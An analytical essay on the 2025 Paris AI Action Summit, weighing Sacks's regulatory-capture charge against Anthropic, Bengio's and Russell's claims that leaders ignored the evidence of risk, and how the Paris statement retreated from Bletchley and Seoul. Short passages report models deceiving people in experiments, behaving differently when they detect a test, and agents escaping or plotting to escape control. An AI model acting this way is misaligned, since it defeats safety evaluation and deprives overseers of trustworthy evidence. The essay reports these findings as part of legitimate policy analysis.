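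Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks believed Anthropic was using fear of AI to win rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply with them, which would remove competition from startups and open-source models. Sacks called this regulatory capture, a slightly different use of the term, which usually means that an industry has gained control of the agency that supervises it. Strict rules can have this effect on competition, because a safety test that costs every developer the same amount is much harder for a small one to afford.

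Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) replied more fully a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption to protect startups. He would have preferred a single federal standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He added that it would make no sense for Anthropic to damage startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

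The exemption is a good answer to the charge as Sacks put it, because a law can't burden small companies with paperwork if it doesn't apply to them. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic profits from startups that build products on Claude but has no such reason to protect a startup that trains a competing model.

Nolan also reports that no other major AI lab backed SB 53, which counts in Anthropic's favor. If the law mainly protected big developers from small ones, Google, Meta and OpenAI should have liked it too. Anthropic may still have gained something its large rivals did not, because it had published its own safety policy in September 2023 and the law required roughly what it was already doing.

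Many people in the argument had interests of their own. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at an investment firm that holds a stake in it. Nvidia, which had similarly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture that summer, sells the chips that Amodei wanted to keep from China. Anthropic responded to Nvidia by restating its support for export controls. It had earlier told Fortune (2025) that the transparency standard Amodei wanted would also cover Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that safety talk is only a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for people who want AI built as fast as possible.

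At the next summit, in India in February 2026, Altman suggested that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate AI, a very different tone from the one he took in Paris. Mensch, whose company Mistral competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, said there that warnings of extreme risk from American executives such as Altman and Amodei were often "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*.

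By August 2026 Sacks had left his post, but he repeated the accusation when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tried very hard to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power but blamed the cost of computing. Sacks then wrote that a federal regulator would handicap the United States against China and be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He wrote that large restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules.

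Sacks had a stronger case in 2026 than in 2025. In Paris, Amodei asked governments to enforce openness about safety plans and to help measure risks, which would put little burden on competitors. By June 2026, he wanted a regulator that could block a model's release. Such a regulator can keep competitors out of the market if the wrong people run it, even if the law exempts small companies, because successful ones eventually outgrow the exemption.

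### How far the motive matters

Anthropic stood to gain from some of what Amodei requested in Paris. Export controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, compulsory safety plans would bind rivals that had been slower to write them, and the Economic Index was good publicity for Claude. But someone who sincerely believed that AI was dangerous and that democracies should build it first would have asked for the same things, so we can't tell from the requests alone which motive came first.

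His other conduct is only slightly more informative. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, though he gives no figure. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that the heads of AI companies, himself included, should make fewer of the decisions about the technology's future, but a company trying to capture its regulator might say the same. He was franker on *Hard Fork* just after the summit, in the remarks that Reece quoted. He said that, apart from wanting the right outcome, much of his thinking was driven by not wanting to "look like a fool" later, a partly selfish motive that still gave him a reason to be right.

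Amodei's motives don't affect whether the summit neglected the risks of advanced AI, which anyone can check by comparing its programme with those of Bletchley and Seoul. CSIS and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who don't sell AI models, reached much the same conclusion as Amodei. OpenAI's executives described governments' priorities in similar terms, although they had good reason to welcome the interest in data centres.

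Amodei's motives matter more where outsiders have to take his word. His complaint was urgent because of a forecast about his own industry. Companies like his hold some of the best evidence for that forecast, and they profit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. The sensible response to that conflict of interest is to let independent evaluators see the evidence, as Amodei has proposed. The case for export controls also needs an independent check, because the policy he thought safest for the world would weaken his competitors. Hassabis's worry about countries racing to shut each other out is a reason to doubt that policy even if Amodei was sincere.

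## Bengio's and Russell's charge that leaders ignored the evidence of risk

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell made much the same complaint as Amodei, but neither ran an AI company. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, led the International AI Safety Report. Russell teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit founded in 2024. Both had a stake in the argument, since Bengio was defending the importance of his own report and Russell's association wants governments to regulate AI. But they relied on published research more than on a forecast from inside the industry, so outsiders can check more of their argument.

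### What Bengio and Russell said

In a post on X as the summit closed, Bengio praised its "important discussions", notably about innovations in health and the environment. He thought these promises would come true only if governments faced the urgent question of frontier models' risks "with realism". He wrote that "science shows" the major risks of AI to be near enough that world leaders must take them "much more seriously", and concluded that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Axios quoted the main point of the post on 12 February, and Zvi Mowshowitz copied a longer version into *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, a furious post on his blog.

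Mowshowitz thought this was far too polite, because he believed the governments in Paris had actively worked against cooperation on safety. But Bengio had tied the benefits France wanted to the risks it preferred not to discuss, which gave France its own reason to care about safety.

Russell spoke earlier and more harshly. In the week before the summit, the newsletter Transformer published a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January and reported that Russell called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Governments could still have changed the text, but according to Transformer they didn't, so his criticism also applies to the signed statement. It doesn't apply to the rest of the summit, which hadn't begun.

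Russell sounded more hopeful on 7 February, when IASEAI ended its conference in Paris. He said the conference and "the cooperative spirit of the AI Summit series" gave him hope, but he wanted action soon, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*.

Negligence is a more serious charge than a missed opportunity. It means that leaders failed in a duty to guard against a danger that they knew about, or should have known about. Neither man set out his argument step by step, but it depends on four claims:

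1. There is credible evidence that advanced AI could cause severe harm.
2. The harm could come soon enough that governments need to act now.
3. Governments had this evidence before the summit.
4. They did not act on it.

### The evidence of severe harm

Most of the evidence was in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio had just finished. In it, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing research on what general-purpose AI could do and what might go wrong. They were much more confident about some dangers than others.

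The experts found that AI systems could already handle hacking tasks of low and medium difficulty and were improving significantly at them. They also found that state-sponsored groups were exploring the use of AI to survey targets. They could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

On biological weapons, they found that recent systems could give some instructions for reproducing known agents and help when something went wrong. In new tests, one system sometimes planned the production of such weapons better than human experts with internet access, and one company raised its rating of the danger from low to medium. But making a real weapon still took a lot of money and skill. Much of the relevant research was classified, so nobody outside government could assess the risk properly.

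The experts were most divided over loss of control, a future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They broadly agreed that the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause this. Some thought it implausible within the next several years, while others thought it likely. A third group thought the likelihood was modest but the risk deserved attention because the harm could be so severe.

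Bengio distinguished between these dangers when he presented the report at the École normale supérieure in Paris on 6 February. He said that "proof is steadily appearing" of risks such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, while he feared a loss of control in the longer term, according to The Sun's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. In his post on X, he referred only to "major risks". This was a fair summary of the research on misuse but too strong for loss of control, which his own experts rated anywhere from implausible to likely.

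MacCarthy was glad that the summit dropped the subject of existential risk, but even he accepted the danger of misuse. Bengio could therefore have made most of his case against the summit without mentioning loss of control.

### How soon

Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, noted in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the experts were also unsure how fast AI would advance, and thought progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. Wildeford still thought the report was well done and that France was "dangerously wrong" to dismiss it.

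The experts couldn't say how fast AI would improve, but Bengio's claim that science had shown the risks to be near makes more sense in light of what the report calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for stronger evidence, it may be too late to prepare. New laws and testing bodies take years to set up, so a government that wants them ready in case AI improves quickly has to start before the experts agree.

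This is a judgment about how to act under uncertainty, and someone could accept every finding in the report and still disagree. Someone who thinks bad regulation is hard to undo, or that rapid progress is very unlikely, might reasonably prefer to wait. Bengio presented the judgment as if it were one of the findings when he wrote that science "shows" a time horizon that "requires" leaders to take the risks more seriously.

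Events around the turn of the year partly supported him. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, pointed out that the International AI Safety Report had to note several times that AI had made important advances between the end of writing in December 2024 and publication in January. The most striking was o3, an OpenAI model that did much better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Encode thought the summit's tone was "fundamentally out of touch" with this pace of progress.

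### Scientists who saw it differently

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gave the summit's keynote. She called for human-centered AI governed by pragmatic, science-based policies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). Bengio, who had spent more than a year assembling the science, could have agreed with that principle.

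The summit's organisers hung banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

Bouverot's claim was wrong about biological weapons and cyberattacks, where researchers had test results. It was easier to defend for loss of control, because nobody had seen AI cause a catastrophe that way. But models had deceived people in laboratory experiments, which is some indirect evidence of the danger.

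Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, disagreed with him on scientific grounds. He has long argued that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, cannot reach human-level intelligence and that researchers will need a different design. If he is right, dangerous autonomous systems depend on a breakthrough that nobody has made yet, so regulators have more time. Knott, a computer scientist from New Zealand who attended several events during the summit week, writes in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* that LeCun called AI regulation "medieval" at a scientific conference that week. Knott thought this conference had attracted more opponents of regulation than IASEAI's.

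LeCun's view of language models is less reassuring about misuse. A system well below human intelligence could still help someone find a flaw in a bank's software, and the report's findings on cyberattacks were about models that already existed.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and had many of the same concerns, said in a remote keynote to the IASEAI conference on 6 February that scientists were as divided over whether AI understands what it processes as they had once been over climate change. He firmly believed that it does. He argued that language models handle words much as a brain does, adjusting the meaning to fit the context, and that their errors resemble those people make when they reconstruct a memory. AI systems also have an advantage over people because they can share trillions of bits of what they have learned at once. Hinton called the conclusion that AI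 would overtake people "very scary". He wanted scientists to reach agreement because they might otherwise misjudge what the systems can do. If he was right about how divided scientists were, Bengio's phrase "science shows" made the field sound more united than it was.

Other speakers at the conference had different priorities, according to Knott's notes. Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued that the main problems with AI are social and political rather than technical, because companies' interests differ from society's. He was most worried about inequality. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's effects on society, spoke about its energy use and warned that more efficient models might increase total consumption, much as better roads can lead to more traffic. Inequality and energy use were both close to France's agenda, so even at a conference on safe AI, some speakers probably approved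 of parts of the summit that Bengio and Russell thought were taking up the time.

### Whether leaders had the evidence and ignored it

The UK-backed report came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit opened. It is 298 pages long, and few heads of government are likely to have read it. A former Chinese ambassador to Britain responded with "TL:DR" (too long, didn't read), according to a summit report by AI for Good, a programme of the UN's telecommunications agency. Still, governments could not plausibly claim to be surprised, because a shorter interim version had been available since the Seoul summit in May 2024 and officials from 30 countries had followed the work through its advisory panel.

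The governments that supported the report had not promised to accept its findings, however. The UN's climate panel inspired the report, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), published by Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward to reject the findings afterwards. The AI experts had full discretion over what they wrote, which kept diplomats from weakening the text but also left governments free to disregard it. France had supported the project, and its envoy could still say that there was no evidence.

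Events at the summit mostly support Bengio and Russell. As Knott observed, the Paris statement does not mention the report. At a workshop for national AI safety institutes that week, speakers called the summit "a wasted opportunity". They said it should have given the report more attention and that politicians should be putting technical safety proposals into practice. AI for Good was milder, describing the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that favored tools over rules.

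"Ignored" does not quite describe every government. Vance told the summit that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". He openly rejected the priority Bengio wanted for safety, and more evidence of the same kind would probably not have changed his mind. Britain moved a little the other way. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, reportedly said that week that the country would regulate AI and make companies submit their models to its safety institute for testing.

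The signatories also did one useful thing for the science when they reaffirmed, in the Paris statement, a commitment to create an independent UN scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established the panel later in 2025, and Bengio co-chaired its first report in 2026 with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Mila. Governments had agreed to the idea before Paris, so the summit deserves only part of the credit. Still, leaders who wanted to hide the evidence would probably not have promised a permanent body to collect it.

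### What the two men had wanted

Russell's association issued a call to action on the last day of its conference, three days before the summit. It was based on the research and discussions there, and had ten points for lawmakers, researchers and the public. The main demands were to:

- recognise the significance of recent developments in AI
- cooperate globally
- adopt binding safety standards
- prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society
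- increase public funding for research.

Most governments at the summit could have accepted all of these except binding standards, which the summit did not produce. France's plans for public-interest AI and for monitoring jobs partly addressed two of them, though neither was mainly about safety.

Russell had asked for more in an interview the day before the call came out. He said that governments "must require cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm, in the form of statistical evidence or a mathematical proof that others could check, and that accepting less would be "just asking for disaster", according to AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025). Engineers in some older industries work to similar standards, but no AI developer could have met Russell's in 2025. Researchers at IASEAI's own conference regarded large language models as opaque, though promising work was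 under way to explain them, according to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association*. It is very hard to prove that a system is safe without knowing how it works. Statistical evidence is easier to gather, but testers would need an enormous number of realistic trials to show that a rare catastrophe is rare enough. Enforcing Russell's rule at once would have stopped the release of the most capable models until developers could meet it. He may well have considered that reasonable, but no government at the summit was close to imposing such a rule.

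In the same interview, Russell called for a ban on autonomous weapons. He was most concerned about small, cheap ones that terrorists could buy by the million and direct at people of a particular age, religion or ethnic group. He said about 75 countries had developed or were using remotely piloted weapons, and most were probably thinking about making them fully autonomous. But more than 100 countries had already declared their opposition to autonomous weapons, and he thought the UN General Assembly had a good chance of passing a resolution for a ban. That support made a ban a much more practical demand than a proof of safety.

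Bengio's post did not list demands, but he and Russell had both signed an earlier paper in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Russell summed up as a call for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". He added that there were more regulations on sandwich shops than on AI companies, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, made the same comparison at the IASEAI conference. He also proposed that the United States and China each ban AGI development at home and then cooperate internationally, because he thought neither country could control the result of a race. Later in 2025, Bengio and Russell both supported a call for international "red lines", limits that no AI developer or user may cross.

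The people at the conference already mostly agreed with each other. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) pointed out that the summit was more politically diverse and that advocates would have to persuade sceptics of regulation. Forrester noticed that hardly any of the businesses that buy AI had come, although they have the most power to insist that their suppliers make it safe.

### How the evidence has moved

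Bengio's team published the second edition of its report in February 2026. General-purpose AI had kept improving rapidly. In 2025, leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and beaten experts with doctorates on science tests, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*. Progress had been much closer to the fast end than the slow end of the range the report's experts had given a year earlier.

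The evidence on misuse was also stronger. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in their attacks, although the experts still could not say whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

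They were more cautious about loss of control. They still thought current systems lacked the abilities to cause it, but the systems were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision. Models were also distinguishing tests from ordinary use more often. This is a problem for every other safety finding, because a model that behaves well only during tests will look safer than it is.

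Russell found this kind of result alarming. At a conference his association held with UNESCO in Paris on 24 February 2026, he said that AI systems were producing "flashing warning signals" in tests and that policymakers should act on them. He discussed AI agents escaping human control or plotting to do so, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026).

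By the autumn, the evidence also included the Hugging Face incident, which happened outside the laboratory, and the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. In January 2025 the experts had said that AI systems could manage hacking tasks of medium difficulty at best, so the danger had grown a great deal in less than two years.

This supports Bengio's point about timing more than Russell's charge of negligence. Governments in February 2025 could not have known which of the experts' scenarios would come true, and it is unfair to judge them as though they had. But they did know that extremely rapid progress was possible and that preparation would take time. It is harder to excuse them for leaving the report out of the Paris statement, since they could easily have added a sentence welcoming it without committing anyone to a particular forecast.

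The United States stopped backing the International AI Safety Report as the evidence of risk grew. It had supported the first edition and commented on drafts of the second, but it declined to sign the final version, according to Bengio. He did not need American support to publish the report, but he said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

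## The charge that the Paris statement retreated from earlier summits

Bengio and Russell accused governments of ignoring evidence. Campaign groups added that many of the same governments had acknowledged the danger in the texts they signed at Bletchley and Seoul, then backed away from that position in Paris. This charge is easier to check than most because the texts are short and public. It holds up well on catastrophic risk, though some critics exaggerated what governments had agreed to at the first two summits.

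### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent its final recommendations to Macron and Bouverot four days before the summit opened, after sending an interim version the previous November. In the covering letter, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, thanked Macron for his leadership and praised the summit's "clear focus on Action".

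*FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) made the most ambitious request, for red lines around AI that autonomously copies or improves itself, seeks power, helps develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. Bello thought leading experts from China and the West were close to a consensus on these red lines, and that France could write it down. She also wanted the hosts to collect and publish the companies' safety frameworks well before the summit, and to persuade leading developers to let independent outsiders verify their systems.

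Other requests would have been easy to meet, since they required no treaty and little agreement between governments. Bello proposed a session in which independent experts would discuss how likely a loss of control was, and a live demonstration of a dangerous capability, such as an AI system's ability to persuade voters. She also suggested that two national safety institutes, perhaps the British and Japanese ones, test the same advanced model and present their results in Paris.

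FLI did not object to France's wider agenda itself. Bello backed an independent foundation for public-interest AI, and the summit launched a similar body, Current AI. For future summits, she suggested two tracks. Countries with critical AI capabilities would discuss the governance of general-purpose systems with their main companies, while a second track explored broader public benefits. Hosts would then not have to choose between a small meeting on risks and a large one on benefits.

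### Tegmark's verdict

Before the summit, Tegmark urged France not to miss the opportunity to act, according to The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation* (2025). In the same report, Bouverot answered the general complaint by saying that the hosts did not want to spend their time "talking only about the risks", because there were real opportunities too.

He called the statement a "step backwards for international and technical collaboration" (Davies, 2025, *Devoid of any meaning*). He also told the Financial Times that the process begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined", according to MacCarthy. CSIS reported that the institute had urged governments not to sign.

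According to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, Tegmark thought the summit should at least have addressed the security concerns in the International AI Safety Report. He also thought it should have turned the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits into requirements for companies to run safety tests before releasing a new system to the public and share the results. The second proposal goes well beyond anything governments had agreed before, so a summit could fail to deliver it without retreating from earlier commitments.

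Tegmark also overstated the earlier agreement. According to Knott, he said the Paris text "completely ignores" the scientific and political consensus about smarter-than-human AI that governments had reached at Bletchley. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention smarter-than-human AI. It covers frontier models, and a superintelligent system would be an extreme case of one, but the 28 governments at Bletchley had not endorsed Tegmark's view of where the technology was heading.

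### What other groups objected to

ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of very powerful AI, took the position closest to FLI's. The week before the summit, its executive director, Andrea Miotti, told Transformer that the leaked draft was a "wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul, and complained that it contained nothing on the global security risks of superintelligent systems. Another expert, whom Transformer did not name, thought governments should at least have declared that they would prepare for the possibility that companies would build AGI within a few years.

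Nick Moës, who ran The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, was much more generous. He called the observatory for AI's energy use an "important step forward" and the plan for a public-interest AI platform "promising". The observatory matched advice his organisation had gathered in a consultation before the summit. He still wanted stronger international efforts against both systemic risks and harms to particular groups.

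On 10 February, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, said the declaration was "not strong enough" and regretted the absence of the earlier summits' safety commitments, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025). It was at least as worried about the power of technology companies. It wanted tools to hold them accountable for harm, and public investment in alternatives so that people would not have to pay "extortionate rent" to a few large firms for a generation.

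Several critics hardly mentioned catastrophe. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, told Davies that the text did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms" that researchers could already see. He also wanted more discussion of smaller countries' access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique thought words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant little unless governments agreed on a definition. She said signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the reference to the integrity of information but regretted the lack of concrete measures.

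*Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* disagreed with FLI about the cause of the summit's problems. Kak and Myers West supported the public-interest vision of AI that they thought the summit had set out to promote, but they thought the "false urgency" of an AI arms race was about to eclipse it. They said industry and governments were setting the real terms behind closed doors.

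The critics made two different complaints. Tegmark and Miotti thought governments had abandoned something they once had, while Leslie, Galissaire and the AI Now directors thought governments had never properly confronted the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute made both complaints. Comparing the Paris statement with the earlier texts can confirm the first complaint but can't rule out the second, because a statement that fully matched Bletchley's could still fail to confront the companies.

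### The three sets of texts compared

Miotti and Moës were reacting to the draft of 30 January, but their comments apply equally to the final text. Transformer called the two texts identical, and they very nearly are. The Canadian government's copy of the final statement fills in the number of participating countries, which the draft had left blank, and spells out an abbreviation. The version EU officials circulated on 7 February has one different sentence, about mapping AI governance. The safety paragraph is the same in all three versions, so public criticism of the draft did not change it.

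The table compares the Bletchley Declaration, the AI Seoul Summit texts and the Paris statement on the five points that mattered most to safety critics.

| Point | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Not mentioned |
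| Testing of models | Safety tests by developers; better testing tools and public expertise | Credible outside evaluations; shared datasets and testing guidelines | "Audit" listed once, among projects a public-interest platform may support |
| Risk thresholds | Not mentioned | Proposals planned before the Paris summit | Not mentioned |
| Developers' duties | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | A "particular responsibility", reaffirmed | None stated; signatories "note" earlier voluntary commitments |
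| Follow-up | A further meeting in 2024; support for a research network | A final scientific report; cooperation between safety institutes | A UN scientific panel and global dialogue; observatories for energy and jobs |

The retreat is clearest on severe risks. At Bletchley, governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and Seoul's ministers went into more detail. In Paris, the only AI risk that signatories specifically promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", which covers disinformation and similar problems. Governments had already raised disinformation at Bletchley.

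However, the language had begun to soften before France took over. The word "catastrophic" appears in neither the Seoul leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement, which used "severe" instead. The leaders of ten countries and the EU referred only to a "broad range of risks" and left the details to their ministers. The change between the two documents that heads of government approved, in Seoul and in Paris, is smaller than the one Tegmark described.

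On risk thresholds, Paris fell short of Seoul but not of Bletchley, where governments had only suggested that countries might classify risks according to their own circumstances. The Seoul promise was also weaker than critics suggested. Transformer wrote that the summit had "secured commitments" to develop risk thresholds, but ministers signed a plan to identify them, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. However, the British government itself had announced the result in a press release headlined *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, so it was fair to ask what had become of that commitment.

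The thresholds are the strongest part of the charge because the ministers had set themselves a date for them. Of the 27 countries whose ministers signed in Seoul, 21 also signed the Paris statement. Those 21 dropped the subject, though one sentence would have been enough to report progress, admit a delay or set a new date.

The follow-up was better in some respects. A permanent UN scientific panel is a firmer promise than Bletchley's hope of meeting again in 2024, and it gives a voice to countries that no summit host had invited. But the Paris statement does not tie the panel to the risks of frontier models or mention the safety institutes that governments had agreed in Seoul to link. The signatories looked forward to events in Kigali, Thailand and elsewhere but did not commit to another summit in the series, although India later hosted one.

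France could say that it had traded depth for breadth, since about twice as many countries signed as at Bletchley. But of the 34 signatories that had signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor a Seoul text in their own name, 21 belong to the EU, which had signed both. Only 13 of the 58 countries were entirely new, among them South Africa, Morocco, Senegal, Thailand and Uruguay. Their support had some value, especially for a host that wanted to bring in poorer countries, but it was a modest gain compared with the loss of the United States and Britain.

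### Whether present harms fared better

If France had simply moved its attention from hypothetical disasters to existing problems, critics such as Leslie should have been pleased. The statement did add some material on existing problems, including a promise to avoid market concentration and the observatories for energy and jobs. Its list of governance questions also includes gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection.

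Yet the Paris statement also dropped some of the most familiar concerns about present-day AI. Governments agreed at Bletchley that bias, privacy, accountability and human oversight all needed attention, and the Seoul ministers repeated most of that list, but none of the four appears in the Paris statement. Davies counts cybersecurity, along with bias and data privacy, among the most pressing risks of AI. The Paris signatories did not name cybersecurity either, though they did want AI to be "secure".

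This weakens the best defence of the French agenda, which is that it put real harms ahead of speculative ones. Tasioulas and colleagues were right that the text reflects wider concerns about sustainability, human rights and the future of work, but signatories mostly treated these as subjects for study or dialogue. Bletchley had not been strong either on accountability, which the Ada Lovelace Institute cared about most. Governments there had merely encouraged companies to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing risk, and the Paris summit dropped that encouragement.

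### The reply that the statement did mention safety

A defender of the text can fairly reply that it addresses safety. Its signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", a phrase that appears twice, and said that societies need trust and safety to benefit from AI. They also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to international cooperation and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. Leaving an earlier promise out of a new declaration also does not cancel it. France, India and China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and nothing they signed in Paris contradicts it.

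This refutes the more extreme versions of the charge. The phrase "completely ignores" is wrong if it means that governments acted as if the Bletchley summit had never happened.

The praise does not refute the main charge, because it is for past work. In the paragraph on the UN panel, participants "reaffirmed their commitment". For the companies' safety promises, they used the much weaker verb "note", which in diplomatic texts means acknowledging something without endorsing it. Since the drafters used explicit language to renew a commitment elsewhere, they clearly chose not to renew these promises. They did not acknowledge the governments' own promise on thresholds at all.

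The safety paragraph ends with its only plans, which are to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to "continue the work on AI transparency". The transparency work could be useful if it required developers to disclose what their tests find, but the signatories did not specify who should disclose what, or to whom. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing, and the wording supports his criticism.

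### Why Britain did not sign

In the statement Davies quoted, Tegmark claimed that the text's weakness "led countries not to sign". This is partly true of Britain. If it were true of both Britain and the United States, their refusals would be valuable support for the safety critics.

In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer gave two reasons: the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance", and it did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". The first reason resembles Galissaire's complaint that nobody had defined the terms. The second is close to what FLI and ControlAI were asking for, since AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons are threats to national security.

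The hosts had a partial answer to the second reason. A footnote in the version of 7 February limited the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with previous summits. That limit explains why the statement omits military AI, but not why it omits terrorists and biological weapons, which ministers had discussed in Seoul under the same limit.

British officials did not adopt the rest of the critics' case. They did not ask for thresholds or compulsory tests, or mention loss of control in their published reasons. Stargardter reported that the spokesman also told Reuters Britain would only sign what was in its "national interest", a phrase that could cover almost any motive.

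Many people suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. A British minister, Alex Norris, denied this on Sky News, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. Vance's speech cannot have been the cause, because Politico reported that Britain would not sign on 10 February, the day before he spoke. But Britain could still have been following Washington, since American reluctance was already known. Bradley had predicted it the previous week, when he said that Britain should strongly consider declining too if the United States stayed out.

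Outside observers disagreed about why Britain refused to sign. Tasioulas and colleagues saw a strategic alignment with the United States. The RUSI commentary that warned of an "AI safety winter" suggested that the refusal might show a willingness to defend what Britain had started at Bletchley, and cited its continued investment in its AI Security Institute. eWeek noted, however, that Britain's recent AI action plan had put innovation first and scarcely mentioned safety. The most likely explanation is that the text gave Britain honest grounds for refusing and that refusing also avoided a disagreement with a new American administration.

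Not everyone who wanted more regulation welcomed the UK's decision not to sign the statement. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, criticised the government the same day in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Full Fact and FLI both wanted governments to do more about AI, but Full Fact thought a country should join a broad agreement, while FLI thought signing a weak one would do harm.

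### Why the United States did not sign

The United States gave no official reason at the time, so its motives have to be inferred from what its representatives said and did that week. Vance told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and he spent most of his speech warning against regulation.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary cites a Times report that the United States had insisted on a statement that did not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. If the report is accurate, the Americans got only the first of these, because the final text has a passage on AI and energy and mentions the UN several times. Mowshowitz thought they refused to sign because of the language about diversity and inclusion, which Bradley had expected to put them off.

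On this account, the American government objected to almost the opposite of what troubled FLI. It wanted less about risk in the text, and would have found a declaration with risk thresholds and compulsory testing harder to sign. Tegmark was therefore wrong to treat both countries' refusals as judgments that the text was too weak. Mowshowitz was more careful, and thought that Britain had given the right reason for refusing but the United States had not.

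American pressure is not a good excuse for the omissions either, because France's plans from November 2024, before Donald Trump took office, already contained nothing on catastrophic harm or thresholds. American pressure may have made it harder to restore these subjects at the last minute.

### France's second declaration

France returned to the subject in November 2026 with a very different text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed a meeting Macron hosted on 9 November with about 50 leaders, executives and experts, many of whom joined by video. Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They warn of misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of risks from misaligned models, "including loss of control".

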